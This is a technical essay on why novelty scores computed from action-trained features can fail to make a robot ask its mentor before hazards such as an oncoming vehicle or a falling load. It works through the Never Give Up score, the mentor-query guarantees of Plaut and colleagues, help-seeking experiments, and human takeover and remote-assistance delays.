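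*Segment to Focus* (2026) describes why codes meant to represent an agent's actions fail when other things are moving. The codes capture whatever changes most from frame to frame, which is usually the agent's own movement in a clean video but often the other moving objects when they are in view. Using a standard segmentation model to restrict the training loss to the relevant part of the image brought the codes closer to the true actions.

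A small amount of action data has a similar effect. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (2025) reports simulations in which changes caused by other agents prevented a simple linear model from learning the true actions, but learning succeeded once 1% of the training data had action labels. The paper also proves that, in its linear model, predicting actions pushes the encoder to ignore such changes if they are uncorrelated with the effects of the agent's own actions. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) studies the harder case where distractors are correlated with the actions, and concludes that supervision is needed. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) adds random changes of colour and viewpoint to recorded demonstrations, and compares action labels with other training signals, such as measured pixel motion, as ways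 to make the codes robust.

These studies cover only distractors, and they examine codes for the change between frames, not the features a novelty score would compare. They are still relevant because the noise can include the movements of other agents, and a car with its own driver is another agent. If 1% of action labels is enough to remove other agents' movements from a code, a little of the same training might remove a car from an encoder's features.

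### Objects the agent can push

A block that the agent can push but not directly command is less controllable than the agent's own body and more controllable than an independent vehicle. Ivashkov and colleagues measured how well their features retain information about such a block in Push-T, a task in which a dot-shaped agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. A linear probe explained 99% of the variance in the agent's position, 95% in the block's position and 66% in the block's orientation. A more flexible probe explained 88% of the variance in the block's orientation.

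The block therefore stays largely decodable, but less well than the agent. A rival model that replaces the inverse loss with a regulariser that spreads out the features did better on the block, with 97% for its position and 93% for its orientation. Boylan and Hokamp (2026), in *No Gaussian Required*, found a related weakness in their model, which learns to pick out the action behind each transition from a batch of candidates. It succeeded in 86.7% of Push-T trials, against 93.2% for a model with the spreading regulariser. They attribute the deficit to the training signal, which "underweights weakly controlled object state". On a scene with a drawer, a window, buttons and a cube, however, their model did better, at 80% against 58%.

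The most favourable result for action-trained features comes from *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In a pushing task with several small objects, a world model trained without an inverse loss failed almost completely. A probe on its features missed the objects' positions by 168 pixels on average in a frame 512 pixels wide, no better than always guessing the average position. Adding an inverse loss cut the error to 15 pixels for the objects, and from 163 pixels to 8.5 for the pusher.

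Training on actions can thus make the features retain objects they would otherwise have lost. Strohm and colleagues call this recovery "an empirical finding", because the action does not determine where the objects are. They also kept the spreading regulariser, which discourages the encoder from discarding information wholesale. The recovery was also fragile, as the error for the objects rose to 72 pixels with a larger encoder and the same number of passes through the data.

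A vehicle that the robot has never touched and has not learned to react to is unlikely to benefit in the same way, because in both datasets contact with the objects was common and the actions depended on where the objects were. In Strohm and colleagues' recordings, a scripted policy circled, nudged and struck the objects, and at least one object moved in about two-thirds of the transitions. The Push-T data came from expert demonstrations of pushing the block.

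### A signal that matters and cannot be controlled

Random dots don't matter to the agent, and blocks respond to its actions. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* studies a feature that determines the agent's reward but that the agent cannot change. In the main environment, the agent sees 12-by-12-pixel images with a corner patch that is either on or off, and it earns a reward when its action matches the patch. In the version relevant here, the patch changes like a coin toss, whatever the agent does.

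The study trained the same encoder with several objectives and used a linear probe to read the patch from the features. After training with an inverse dynamics objective on random actions, the probe was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a second, grid-based environment it was right 60% of the time, with large differences between training runs. When the encoder was trained to reconstruct the image instead, the probe was always right in both environments. The inverse dynamics features in the main environment still varied in about 40 directions, so the encoder had dropped the patch in particular while keeping plenty of other information.

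Of the 2026 experiments, this one is closest to the case of a hazard, but it has two weaknesses as evidence about hazards. The patch is the only thing in the main environment that could respond to an action, and in this version it doesn't, so an inverse model has nothing from which to infer random actions and is almost guaranteed to fail. This may also explain why the model can learn to represent the patch when actions depend on it, but did not learn to represent the fruit when actions depended on the fruit. The patch is then the only clue to the action, whereas in *catcher* the paddle also reveals it.

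The other weakness is that a vehicle is usually more predictable than a coin toss. When the patch changed less often in the study, an encoder trained only to predict its own future features began to retain information about it.

Training the encoder to predict rewards also preserved the patch. This is consistent with Rakelly and colleagues' proof because the patch affects the reward at the same step, while an approaching vehicle does not affect it until it arrives.

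The fruit falls predictably, but its encoder incurred a penalty for every extra piece of information. No model could predict the patch, though the features had ample room for it. Neither experiment tested a predictable object, such as a vehicle approaching at a steady speed, with an encoder that had room to spare and no penalty for using it. A robot using the encoder from *Never Give Up* would face roughly that situation.

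## How a missing feature keeps the distance low and the mentor uncalled

An approaching vehicle can trigger an alarm based on a distance-based novelty score only if it changes the features enough. The change required depends on the formula that converts distances into a score and on the rule for when to ask the mentor.

### From ten neighbours to one score

A delivery robot has spent the morning driving up and down one street, computing the episodic score from *Never Give Up* as it goes. At each step it does the following:

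1. It turns the camera image into features φ(s) with the action-trained encoder.
2. It searches its memory, which holds the features of up to 30,000 earlier moments in the same episode, for the ten nearest to φ(s).
3. It divides the squared distance to each neighbour by a running average of such squared distances. A result of 1 means that the neighbour lies at the typical distance.
4. It subtracts 0.008 from each result and replaces negative numbers with zero.
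5. It converts each result x into a similarity K = ε/(x + ε), where ε is a small constant. An exact match has a similarity of 1, and a neighbour at the typical distance has a similarity close to ε.
6. It adds up the ten similarities and computes the score:

score = 1 / (√(K₁ + K₂ + … + K₁₀) + 0.001)

The formula is modeled on older exploration bonuses that shrink with the square root of the number of visits to a state. A robot with a camera almost never sees exactly the same image twice, so the formula uses the sum of similarities instead of a visit count.

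A vehicle comes towards the robot on a stretch of road it has already passed ten times, but the features omit the vehicle. All ten neighbours match, so the similarities add up to 10, the square root is 3.162 and the score is about 0.32, the same as on the empty road. At an ordinary moment, with all ten neighbours at the typical distance and ε at 0.001, the similarities add up to about 0.01 and the score is about 9.9. The robot's score when facing a possible crash is therefore a thirtieth of the ordinary value.

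The lowest score these settings allow is 0.32. The method sets the score to zero when the square root plus the small constant exceeds 8, but with ten neighbours that sum can't exceed 3.163. Reaching the cut-off would take 64 exact matches.

The paper gives conflicting values for ε. The main text gives 0.001 for all experiments, but the appendix lists 0.0001 for the Atari games and 0.01 for the maze with coloured walls. With the appendix values, the ordinary score would be about 30.5 for the Atari games and 3.2 for the maze. The score for ten exact matches stays at 0.32 because an exact match has a similarity of 1 whatever ε is.

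### In the features but not in the distance

The subtraction in step 4 makes the score ignore small differences. The square root of 0.008 is about 0.09, so anything that shifts the features by less than 9% of the typical distance counts as an exact match. If the ten neighbours all show the same place without the vehicle, and ε is 0.001, the score depends on the vehicle's effect on the features as follows:

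| Shift caused by the vehicle, as a share of the typical distance | Score |
|---|---|
| 8% or less | 0.32 |
| 10% | 0.55 |
| 20% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 4.9 |
| 100% | 9.9 |

A vehicle that the encoder represents only weakly may therefore have no effect. The typical distance also changes over time, because it is a running average. On a monotonous road, the features vary little, so a given shift is a large share of the typical distance. After a drive through varied streets, the same shift is a smaller share, so the same vehicle gets a lower score.

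This limits what a designer can learn about an alarm by inspecting the encoder with probes. A probe learns to weight whichever combination of features reveals an object, even if that combination hardly varies, whereas the distance weights every feature equally. A probe could detect the vehicle every time from features that the vehicle shifts by 5% of the typical distance, and the score would still be 0.32. If a probe can't detect an object, the alarm probably can't either, but a probe's success doesn't show that the alarm will sound.

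Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested their features in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player moves through a series of rooms. A linear classifier trained on the features identified the current room with an error rate slightly above 20%, compared with 96% for guessing. The room isn't needed to predict the player's action, so this is evidence that an encoder trained only on the inverse loss can keep information the loss doesn't require. Such an encoder might keep the vehicle too, although a distant vehicle changes only a small part of the image, unlike a new room, which changes all of it.

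The number of keys the player holds may be a closer comparison. When the group replaced the learned features with hand-made ones that included the key count, the agent tried different combinations of keys and doors in successive episodes, which it had not done with the learned features. The group explains that the signal from the keys was presumably too weak for the score to distinguish the situations. The agent can pick up and use keys, so even something it controlled may have been too faint to affect the distance.

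### The module that sees the whole image

*Never Give Up* also contains a second module, which uses random network distillation. Its networks take the image itself as input, not the action-trained features, so an unfamiliar vehicle can raise its prediction error. The method converts the error into a factor

α = 1 + (error − mean error) / standard deviation

and multiplies the episodic score by α, after raising any value below 1 to 1 and cutting any value above 5 to 5. The factor reaches 5 when the error is four standard deviations above its mean. If the vehicle is that surprising, the score rises from 0.32 to about 1.6.

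That is still far below the 9.9 of an ordinary moment. A designer could set the alarm at 1.6 to catch the vehicle, but it would then also sound whenever the ten neighbours lay at more than 18% of the typical distance, which would be most of the time. Multiplying the scores causes this problem, because a low episodic score keeps the product low however large the error becomes. Random network distillation could serve as an alarm by itself, but harmless changes would set off false alarms.

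### When the agent asks

The episodic memory causes another problem for an alarm, even when the features include the vehicle. The robot stores every frame, so after ten frames of a slow approach, the nearest neighbours may all be earlier frames of the same approach. In that case, the score jumps when the vehicle appears but falls while it is still coming. This suits exploration, where states the agent has just seen should score low.

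The mentor scheme avoids this by storing only situations in which the agent has asked. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, published an early version of the rule, and Plaut and colleagues later generalised it. The agent keeps a list of pairs, each consisting of a situation and the action that the mentor chose there. The list starts empty. At each time step:

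1. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action, such as "drive on".
2. The agent takes the pairs in which the mentor chose that same action and finds the one whose situation is nearest to the present one.
3. If the distance exceeds the query threshold ε, or if there is no such pair, the agent asks. It then takes the mentor's action and adds the new pair to the list.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

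(This ε is a distance and has nothing to do with the constant in the exploration score.)

The underlying learning algorithm also queries the mentor at random moments to improve its proposals. In the later version, the agent carries out its own proposal at those moments even if the mentor's answer differs. A random query can therefore help the robot deal with later vehicles, but not with the one now approaching.

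Comparing only situations with the same action gives some protection. If the mentor has only ever told the robot to drive on, and the learning algorithm proposes pulling onto the verge, the robot asks the mentor even if the road looks familiar. This could happen if the algorithm has its own access to the camera image, as the policies in the curiosity experiments did. But the robot needs the mentor most when the algorithm proposes driving on, and the comparison gives no protection in that case.

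In the model, when the agent does ask, it sees the mentor's answer before it acts in the same time step. This leaves out any delay, which matters a good deal when a vehicle is a few seconds away.

### What the guarantee assumes

Write μ(s, a) for the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in situation s, and π(s) for the mentor's action there. Local generalization requires a constant L such that, for every pair of situations s and s′,

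|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L·‖s − s′‖

The left side is the change in safety when the agent, in situation s, takes the action the mentor showed it in s′. The right side is L times the distance between the two situations. If L is 2 and the situations are 0.01 apart, using the mentor's action lowers safety by at most two percentage points.

The guarantee concerns regret, meaning how much worse the agent does than the mentor. In its additive form, the bound on the total probability of catastrophe that the agent adds is

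regret ≤ L·ε·R

where R bounds the expected number of steps on which the learning algorithm's proposal differs from the mentor's choice. The reasoning is short. If the agent makes a mistake without asking, it must be within ε of a situation where the mentor chose the same action. By local generalization the mistake then costs at most L·ε, and there are at most R mistakes on average.

The later paper sets ε to T^(−1/(n+1)), where T is the number of time steps and n the number of dimensions in which the agent measures distance. The regret is then of order

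L·T^(−1/(2n+2))·(d·log T + 1/σ)

Here d measures how rich the set of possible mentor policies is, and σ measures how widely the environment spreads its situations rather than concentrating them on a few. Another version, without the σ term, covers a fully adversarial environment. As T grows, the expression tends to zero. The number of queries grows more slowly than T, so the agent asks less and less often.

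With many features, random queries take extremely long to become rare. In the theorem, the agent queries the mentor at random on a fraction T^(−1/(2n+2)) of the steps, where T is the number of steps and n the number of features. Over a million steps, that is about 3% with a single feature and 81% with 32, a size that worked well in *Never Give Up*. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are only barely sublinear when n is large, and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. A working robot would have to make fewer random queries than this and rely more on the distance test.

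### Where the premise fails

Let s be the road with an oncoming vehicle and s′ the same road when it is clear. The mentor pulls over in s and drives on in s′. In the simplest case pulling over in s is perfectly safe and driving on is certain to end in a crash, so the left side of the inequality is 1 − 0 = 1. If the features omit the vehicle, the two situations have the same embedding and the distance between them is 0. Local generalization then requires

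1 ≤ L·0

which is false for every L.

Yesterday the robot asked the mentor on the clear road, and its list contains that embedding with the action "drive on". Today a vehicle is coming, and the learning algorithm again proposes driving on. The nearest matching pair is at distance 0, which cannot exceed any threshold, so the robot drives on without asking.

Adjusting the threshold cannot fix this. At any threshold, a robot with the same list of features and the same proposed action asks either in both situations or in neither. If it asks on 2% of its passes along the clear road, it also asks on 2% of its passes with a vehicle coming, as long as the vehicle changes neither the features nor the proposals. For this hazard, it does no better than a robot that asks at random at the same rate.

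If the features retain a trace of the vehicle, the inequality can hold, but only with a large L. At a distance of 0.01, L has to be at least 100. The bound on the loss from one mistake, L·ε, is then informative only when ε is below 0.01, because no mistake can lose more than 1. Lowering the threshold that far means querying the mentor much more often. One term in the bound on the number of queries grows as 1/εⁿ, where n is the number of features, so reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies that term by 100 with two features and by 10³² with 32. Real data rarely fill all 32 dimensions, so the true increase would be smaller, but it could still be more than a mentor can answer.

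The theorem also doesn't match this case because it treats the mentor's policy as a function of the state, with one action for each state. A human mentor sees the vehicle and gives two different answers in situations that the robot's features represent as one. Plaut and colleagues list total observability, the assumption that the agent sees everything relevant about the state, among the limits of their work. An encoder that drops the vehicle breaks that assumption even if the camera recorded the vehicle.

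Those conflicting answers could help a designer discover that a feature is missing. If the robot happens to ask while a vehicle is coming, perhaps because the street is new to it, and asks again nearby when the road is clear, its list may contain two different actions for nearly the same embedding. From then on, both actions look familiar there. But a designer who found such a conflict in the list would have direct evidence that the mentor was using something the features lacked. Searching for conflicts works only for hazards that were present during at least one query.

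The theorem still stands, because it assumes local generalization, but a designer can't simply drop that assumption. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues consider payoffs under which any departure from the mentor's action is fatal. They prove that an agent with a limited number of queries can't avoid every mistake in this setting, even when the mentor's policy is easy to learn and the situations are well spread out. Merging a clear road with a deadly one creates a case of this kind.

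### What the distance has to separate

Plaut and colleagues anticipate part of this objection with the example of a spot on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumped for any spot over 3 millimetres, an encoding that recorded size as a single number would place spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres close together, and local generalization might fail. They answer that a better encoding would represent the two cases as different, and that the agent doesn't need access to such an encoding or knowledge of L. It needs only a "nearest-neighbor distance oracle", a way to find out how far the present situation is from the relevant earlier ones. The 2024 paper calls its algorithm "agnostic to feature embedding" for the same reason and suggests that the score from an existing detector of unfamiliar inputs could serve as the distance.

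This reply is correct about the algorithm, which never looks at individual features. It doesn't help a robot whose distances come from the wrong features. A suitable encoding may well exist, but the theorem applies only if the distances the robot computes are the distances in that encoding. Dividing the inequality by L shows what they must satisfy:

‖s − s′‖ ≥ (safety lost by using the mentor's action from s′ in s) / L

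With L at 10, a clear road and a road where continuing to drive means certain death must be at least 0.1 apart. The features must therefore separate situations according to how dangerous it would be to confuse them, whether or not the agent's actions caused the difference.

The inequality sets a minimum distance but no maximum. Features that record every leaf may place two equally safe roads far apart, which causes extra queries but is consistent with local generalization. Features that leave out the vehicle reduce queries, but local generalization then fails. A designer who reuses features built for exploration will avoid extra queries but may still miss the vehicle, because those features were not chosen to detect it.

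The later paper relies on computing distances perfectly, which it compares to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and it calls that "a major open problem".

### Experiments with agents that ask

Several groups have built neural agents that ask for help or receive corrections when some signal crosses a threshold. The experiment closest to the missing vehicle is the coin game in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, where the agent mostly asked for help after it had passed the coin. The researchers suspected that uncertainty over actions was the wrong signal, so they tried a distance computed with Deep SVDD instead. Deep SVDD trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a central point and treats distance from that point as a sign of unfamiliarity. One version took the game image as input, and another took the agent's own features.

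The version that used the agent's features did better than the one that used images. But it asked for help throughout the level, with no apparent connection to when the misplaced coin appeared. An agent that asked at random did about as well as either version, and clearly better than agents that asked when they were unsure of their actions. This is probably because random requests are spread over the whole level, so some come before the mistake.

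To find the best a trigger could do, the researchers trained two more directly on the test levels, which a real agent could not do. The trigger that received the image learned to call the mentor on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and on none when it was absent. The trigger that received the agent's features called the mentor on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and on 13.4% without it, because it had learned to call near ledges, where coins often lay. The researchers concluded that the agent's features did not represent the coin at all, so no unsupervised trigger built on them could respond to it.

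This is the same failure as with the vehicle, but it has a different cause. The agent's features came from training on rewards, which it could earn without noticing the coin. The coin was also a stationary goal, and the agent lost only a reward by missing it. In both cases, however, once the features leave out an object, requests for help no longer depend on it.

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, extended the comparison to 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. The score was the reward earned minus a penalty for using the expert. No method came first in more than 3 environments. Asking the expert at random, with a tuned probability, again beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Triggers based on the agent's confidence in its actions significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments.

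Danesh and colleagues also trained triggers with access to the test environments and the expert, and varied the triggers' inputs. In 15 of the 19 environments, including the raw observation gave better results than using only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. The researchers infer that an agent trained only to do its task doesn't acquire easily extractable information about when it needs help. Their environments penalize the agent for poor performance but not for irreparable harm, so the rankings don't show which trigger would be safest.

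A novelty score did work well as a trigger in *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (Biré, Kobanda and colleagues, 2024). An expert takes control when the prediction error exceeds a threshold and keeps it until the error has stayed low for a set number of steps, a rule meant to prevent a stream of very short interventions. In a racing game, a navigation game and a simulated running robot, the method matched or exceeded the final performance of earlier methods while requiring much less from the expert.

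The trigger in that study computed novelty from the agent's state. For the racing game, Biré and colleagues describe a state that can include the car's position, its speed and raycasts, which measure the distance to surrounding objects along fixed lines. A designer chose which quantities went into the score, so there was no encoder that could discard an obstacle. The requests were meant to collect better training data, so missing one reduced learning rather than causing a crash.

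A distance score can still be a poor alarm when its features retain more information. *RESETTLE* (2026), which presents a system for correcting robot arms mid-task, compared two triggers under seven kinds of change, including new lighting, camera angles and object layouts. One measured distance between features from V-JEPA, a general-purpose video model, and the other measured disagreement among the robot policy's own action proposals. Feature distance separated failures from successes poorly. Its trigger rate was at most about 23 percentage points higher in failed runs than in successful ones, and under one kind of change it was slightly higher in successful runs.

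V-JEPA learns from video by predicting hidden parts of it, so a filter for controllable things can't explain this result. A change of lighting can move the features a long way without endangering the task, and a grasp can fail in a scene that looks ordinary. The researchers adopted action disagreement to detect trouble, but it can also miss hazards, because a policy that doesn't register a vehicle may consistently propose driving on.

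*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) replaces distance with a probe trained to compute a failure score from a robot policy's internal features. When the score crosses a calibrated threshold, the system pauses the policy, applies a correction suited to the predicted kind of failure, and then resumes it. In one simulated task, a robot that would have left a mug on the table put it on the shelf after such a correction. A trained probe can give weight to a faint signal that a distance measure would miss. But it needs examples of failure to train on, which a designer may not have for a new kind of hazard, and it can't recover information the features have lost.

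None of these experiments used features trained with an inverse dynamics model to decide when to ask the mentor. The formulas above imply that an agent using a controllability-based score would not call the mentor if the score's features omitted an approaching vehicle, but no experiment has tested this end to end.

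## An oncoming vehicle and a falling object, timed against the mentor's reply

Plaut and colleagues' model leaves out the mentor's delay. A real mentor needs time to look at the scene and respond, and the robot then needs time to carry out the action. A score that rises two seconds before a crash may therefore rise too late to prevent it.

### The help deadline

The help deadline is the last moment at which a query can still prevent the collision:

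help deadline = time of contact − mentor's delay − duration of the evasive action

The mentor's delay runs from the robot's query to the moment it has the answer. If a hazard approaches at a steady speed, the robot must ask at a distance equal to that speed times the sum of the two delays. The robot cannot react until its sensors pick up the hazard, so if the hazard is in view for less time than the two delays combined, no trigger that responds to it can bring help in time.

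### An oncoming vehicle

The figures in this example are assumptions. A robot is driving along a straight road at 10 metres per second, and a vehicle is coming towards it at 20 metres per second, so the gap closes at 30 metres per second. The vehicle becomes visible at 150 metres, which leaves 5 seconds until contact. The mentor takes 2 seconds to reply, and pulling onto the verge takes 1.5 seconds. The help deadline is therefore 5 − 2 − 1.5 = 1.5 seconds after the vehicle becomes visible, when it is still 105 metres away. If a bend hid the vehicle until it was 100 metres away, even an immediate query would be too late.

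The table shows two novelty scores as the vehicle approaches. Both use the formula from *Never Give Up*, but one compares controllable features and the other compares raw images. The robot has passed this spot ten times on a clear road, and only the vehicle is new. At 15 metres, the vehicle is assumed to change the image by the typical distance between neighbours, which gives a score of 9.9, the same as an ordinary moment.

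| Time after first sight | Distance | Image area, as a share of the area at 15 m | Score on controllable features | Score on raw images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 150 m | 1% | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 1.5 s (help deadline) | 105 m | 2% | 0.32 | 1.2 |
| 3 s | 60 m | 6% | 0.32 | 2.4 |
| 4 s | 30 m | 25% | 0.32 | 4.9 |
| 4.5 s | 15 m | 100% | 0.32 | 9.9 |
| 5 s | contact | fills the image | can rise | above 9.9 |

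The controllability-based score can stay at its minimum of 0.32 until the vehicle hits the robot, because until then the robot's actions have the same effects as on an empty road. The score would be higher if the encoder happened to retain some information about the vehicle.

At contact, those effects change. The robot's features may now differ from everything in memory, so the score can jump. The forward model's error in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module can jump too, because the model predicted the features of a robot still moving forward. But these jumps come 3.5 seconds after the help deadline, and a light bump might not cause them at all because it resembles braking.

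### A distant vehicle is small in the image

A score on raw images has the vehicle in its input from the start, but it still rises late because the vehicle takes up little of the image until it is close. The vehicle's width and height in the image are each inversely proportional to its distance, so its area is proportional to 1/distance². At 105 metres, the vehicle covers (15/105)², or about 2%, of the area it covers at 15 metres. This percentage only doubles, from 1% to 2%, in the 1.5 seconds before the help deadline, but it rises from 25% to 100% in the half-second the vehicle takes to close from 30 to 15 metres.

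This makes it hard to choose a query threshold. The designer would have to set it at 1.2 or lower to catch the vehicle at the help deadline, but ordinary moments score about 9.9, so the robot would ask almost constantly. A threshold of 9.9 would trigger a query at 15 metres, half a second before contact and three seconds after the help deadline. The query would also be late in slower traffic. At a closing speed of 15 metres per second, the robot has to ask by 52.5 metres, so a query at 15 metres is 2.5 seconds late.

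The table also makes the raw-image score look better than it would on a real street, because its figures hold only if nothing but the vehicle changes. Shadows and leaves alter far more of the image than a distant vehicle does.

Low resolution adds to the problem. At the 42 by 42 pixels that Pathak and colleagues used, a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres tall covers about a tenth of one pixel at 105 metres if the camera has a 90-degree field of view. At 15 metres it covers about five of the 1,764 pixels. An encoder given these frames has almost no information about the vehicle at the help deadline, however the designer trains it.

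A camera with 1,920 by 1,080 pixels would show the same car at 105 metres as a patch of about 16 by 14 pixels. That may be enough for a detector trained to recognise vehicles, but the patch is about 0.01% of the image, so it hardly affects an image distance that weights every pixel equally.

### A falling object

Suppose a load breaks loose from a crane 20 metres above the robot. Without air resistance, it would land after √(2 × 20 / 9.81) ≈ 2.0 seconds. The mentor again takes 2 seconds to reply, and the robot needs 0.5 seconds to step aside. The help deadline is 2.0 − 2 − 0.5 = −0.5 seconds, half a second before the load starts to fall.

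With these delays, no query after the release can help, however high the score is. A query could help only if the load fell more than ½ × 9.81 × 2.5² ≈ 31 metres, and at that height the robot would have to ask at the instant of release. The start of a fall is also hard to notice, because the load drops only 1.2 metres in the first half-second.

The robot therefore has to ask before it goes under the load. The deadline then depends on when the robot enters the danger zone, which it controls. If it moves at 1.5 metres per second and needs half a second to stop, it must ask at least 3.75 metres before the zone. Even a mentor who took 10 seconds would answer in time if the robot asked 16 metres away. The robot can also wait outside the zone until the answer comes.

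A controllability-based score gives the robot no particular reason to ask the mentor when there is a hanging load, because the features can omit the load just as they can omit the vehicle. On an unfamiliar site the score might be high because the place is new, but after ten uneventful passes it could be 0.32 whether or not a load is hanging there.

A forward-facing camera can also lose sight of the load. If it sees up to 45 degrees above the horizontal, a load 20 metres above it leaves the image once the robot is less than 20 metres away horizontally. After that, a score computed from the current image cannot reflect the load, even if it uses every pixel. The robot has to ask the mentor while the load is still in view, or remember having seen it.

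The other option is for the mentor to approve a safe action, such as a sidestep, in advance. A sidestep takes half a second of the two-second fall, which leaves 1.5 seconds to detect that the load is falling. The robot would need a sensor that points upwards and a trigger that responds to the load's movement.

### How long people take to respond

The assumed two-second reply is a little faster than the average for drivers taking over from an automated car, the closest situation that researchers have measured in detail. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. They averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In highly urgent situations, which included collisions at most 8 seconds away, the average was 2.25 seconds.

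These times end when the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button, so the evasive action takes additional time. Li, Xuan and Li (2023), in *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, likewise treat the driver's reaction as the first phase of a takeover, followed by control and recovery.

With the measured averages in place of the assumed reply, and the same evasive actions as before, the limits become:

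| Mentor's delay | Vehicle: latest distance for a query | Vehicle: time from first sight to help deadline | Falling object: smallest drop at which a query could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 s (assumed) | 105 m | 1.50 s | 31 m |
| 2.25 s (average in urgent takeovers) | 113 m | 1.25 s | 37 m |
| 2.72 s (average in all takeovers) | 127 m | 0.78 s | 51 m |

How quickly people respond depends on what they are doing and how the request reaches them. In Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, holding a device such as a phone lengthened response time by 1.33 seconds on average, while having already taken over once in the same experiment shortened it by one second. In a handful of studies, adding sound to a visual-only request shortened it by 1.41 seconds. A mentor with free hands, some practice and an audible alarm might therefore respond faster than average.

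The fastest responses would change the conclusion about the falling load. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which people braked for a conspicuous red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average. A mentor who responded that fast would move the help deadline to about 0.65 seconds after the release. But those people were expecting one signal and had one response ready. A mentor who has to look at an unfamiliar scene and decide which way the robot should step would probably be slower.

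Many people are also much slower than average. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, warn that takeover times are typically right-skewed, so a designer who plans for the average leaves slower drivers too little time. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites a range of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for non-critical takeovers. Those drivers were in no hurry, so the range doesn't show how long an emergency reply would take. In the vehicle example, though, any reply that takes more than 3.5 seconds is too late, even if the robot asks as soon as it sees the vehicle.

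A quick response may also come before the person has understood the scene. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge responding to transition demands*, published by the UK government, reports response times of 3 to 20 seconds in studies of how drivers regain awareness after a takeover request. People notice what is there quickly but need longer to work out how it will affect the road ahead. A mentor has to do both to choose between braking and pulling onto the verge.

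The studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed recommend giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds in total. On average, the recommended time exceeded the takeover time by 6.0 seconds. One study tested margins of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds and found that 4 was the shortest that kept collisions within its preset limit. With those 4 seconds added to the urgent average of 2.25 seconds, the robot would have to send its query when the vehicle was about 188 metres away, before the robot could see it. A robot may need a shorter margin, since a human driver also needs that time to steady the car, and a robot might complete the manoeuvre faster.

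Asking much earlier is also risky. Liang and colleagues note that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm, which is dangerous if they then ignore it. A mentor who receives dozens of queries about clear roads could also start ignoring them.

Late requests also occur in real cars. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two vehicles whose automated steering reached its limits. In the scenarios where the vehicles left their lane, one issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds beforehand and the other 0.47 seconds. An average driver would have responded more than two seconds after the car left the lane. The tests show that a correct alarm can come too late for a human to use, though they did not involve novelty scores.

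### What remote helpers can do in an imminent collision

Companies that operate driverless taxis and trucks already employ people in a role like the mentor's. These remote helpers answer requests from vehicles that meet something unusual. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their helpers work and how long communication takes.

In their replies, the companies describe systems that do not depend on a helper to prevent a crash. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that a missing reply should not affect safety, because the truck would make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo wrote that its requests "aren't designed to help the AV with real-time collision avoidance" and that the car's own driving system handles evasive action. Zoox gave a similar answer about its robotaxis.

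Helpers give judgement on situations that can wait. They interpret an unusual road closure, suggest a path around an obstacle or approve a plan that the vehicle has proposed. At Motional, the vehicle typically asks for help when it is standing still or moving very slowly. It then decides whether it can follow the advice safely.

Two of the companies described ways for a helper to move a vehicle directly, but only at very low speeds. A Tesla operator can take control at 2 miles per hour or less and then drive at up to 10. Waymo's tool lets a specially trained helper move a stopped car forwards at 2 miles per hour to get it onto the shoulder, but the company had used it only in training. At 2 miles per hour, a car travels about 1.3 metres in the 1.5 seconds the example allows for evasive action.

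Driving a fast-moving vehicle remotely would be much harder. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) cites a judgement by Cummings and colleagues that requiring a remote operator to take over at high speed within seconds would be unsafe. The operator needs time to get oriented and react, and the connection adds a delay. Mutzenich (2022), in a thesis on how long remote operators need to understand a scene, considers it inevitable that they will be less aware of the situation than someone in the vehicle.

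The connection accounts for only a small part of the delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) gives one-way delays for several companies. Waymo's median is 150 milliseconds for helpers in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Nuro's figure is 200. At Motional, data take 300 milliseconds to reach the helper and 80 to return. The worst cases are 333 milliseconds at Zoox and 500 at May Mobility.

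Adding Motional's round-trip time of 0.38 seconds to the average takeover time gives a reply after 3.1 seconds. In the vehicle example, the robot would have to ask within 0.4 seconds of first seeing the vehicle at 138 metres. The 3.1-second estimate is probably optimistic, because it assumes that a helper is free at once and understands the scene as quickly as a driver in the seat. Waymo reports that an average exchange, including the helper's review and answer, takes "a matter of seconds", which is too vague to show whether a typical reply would meet the 3.5-second limit.

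The helpers are also unlikely to notice a hazard that the vehicle has missed. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), they do not monitor vehicles continuously and respond only to requests. About 70 were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The first serious safety concern in Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* is that the vehicle's computer has to know when it needs help. A robot with a controllability-based trigger could fail to recognize that need, and a faster helper or connection would not correct the failure.

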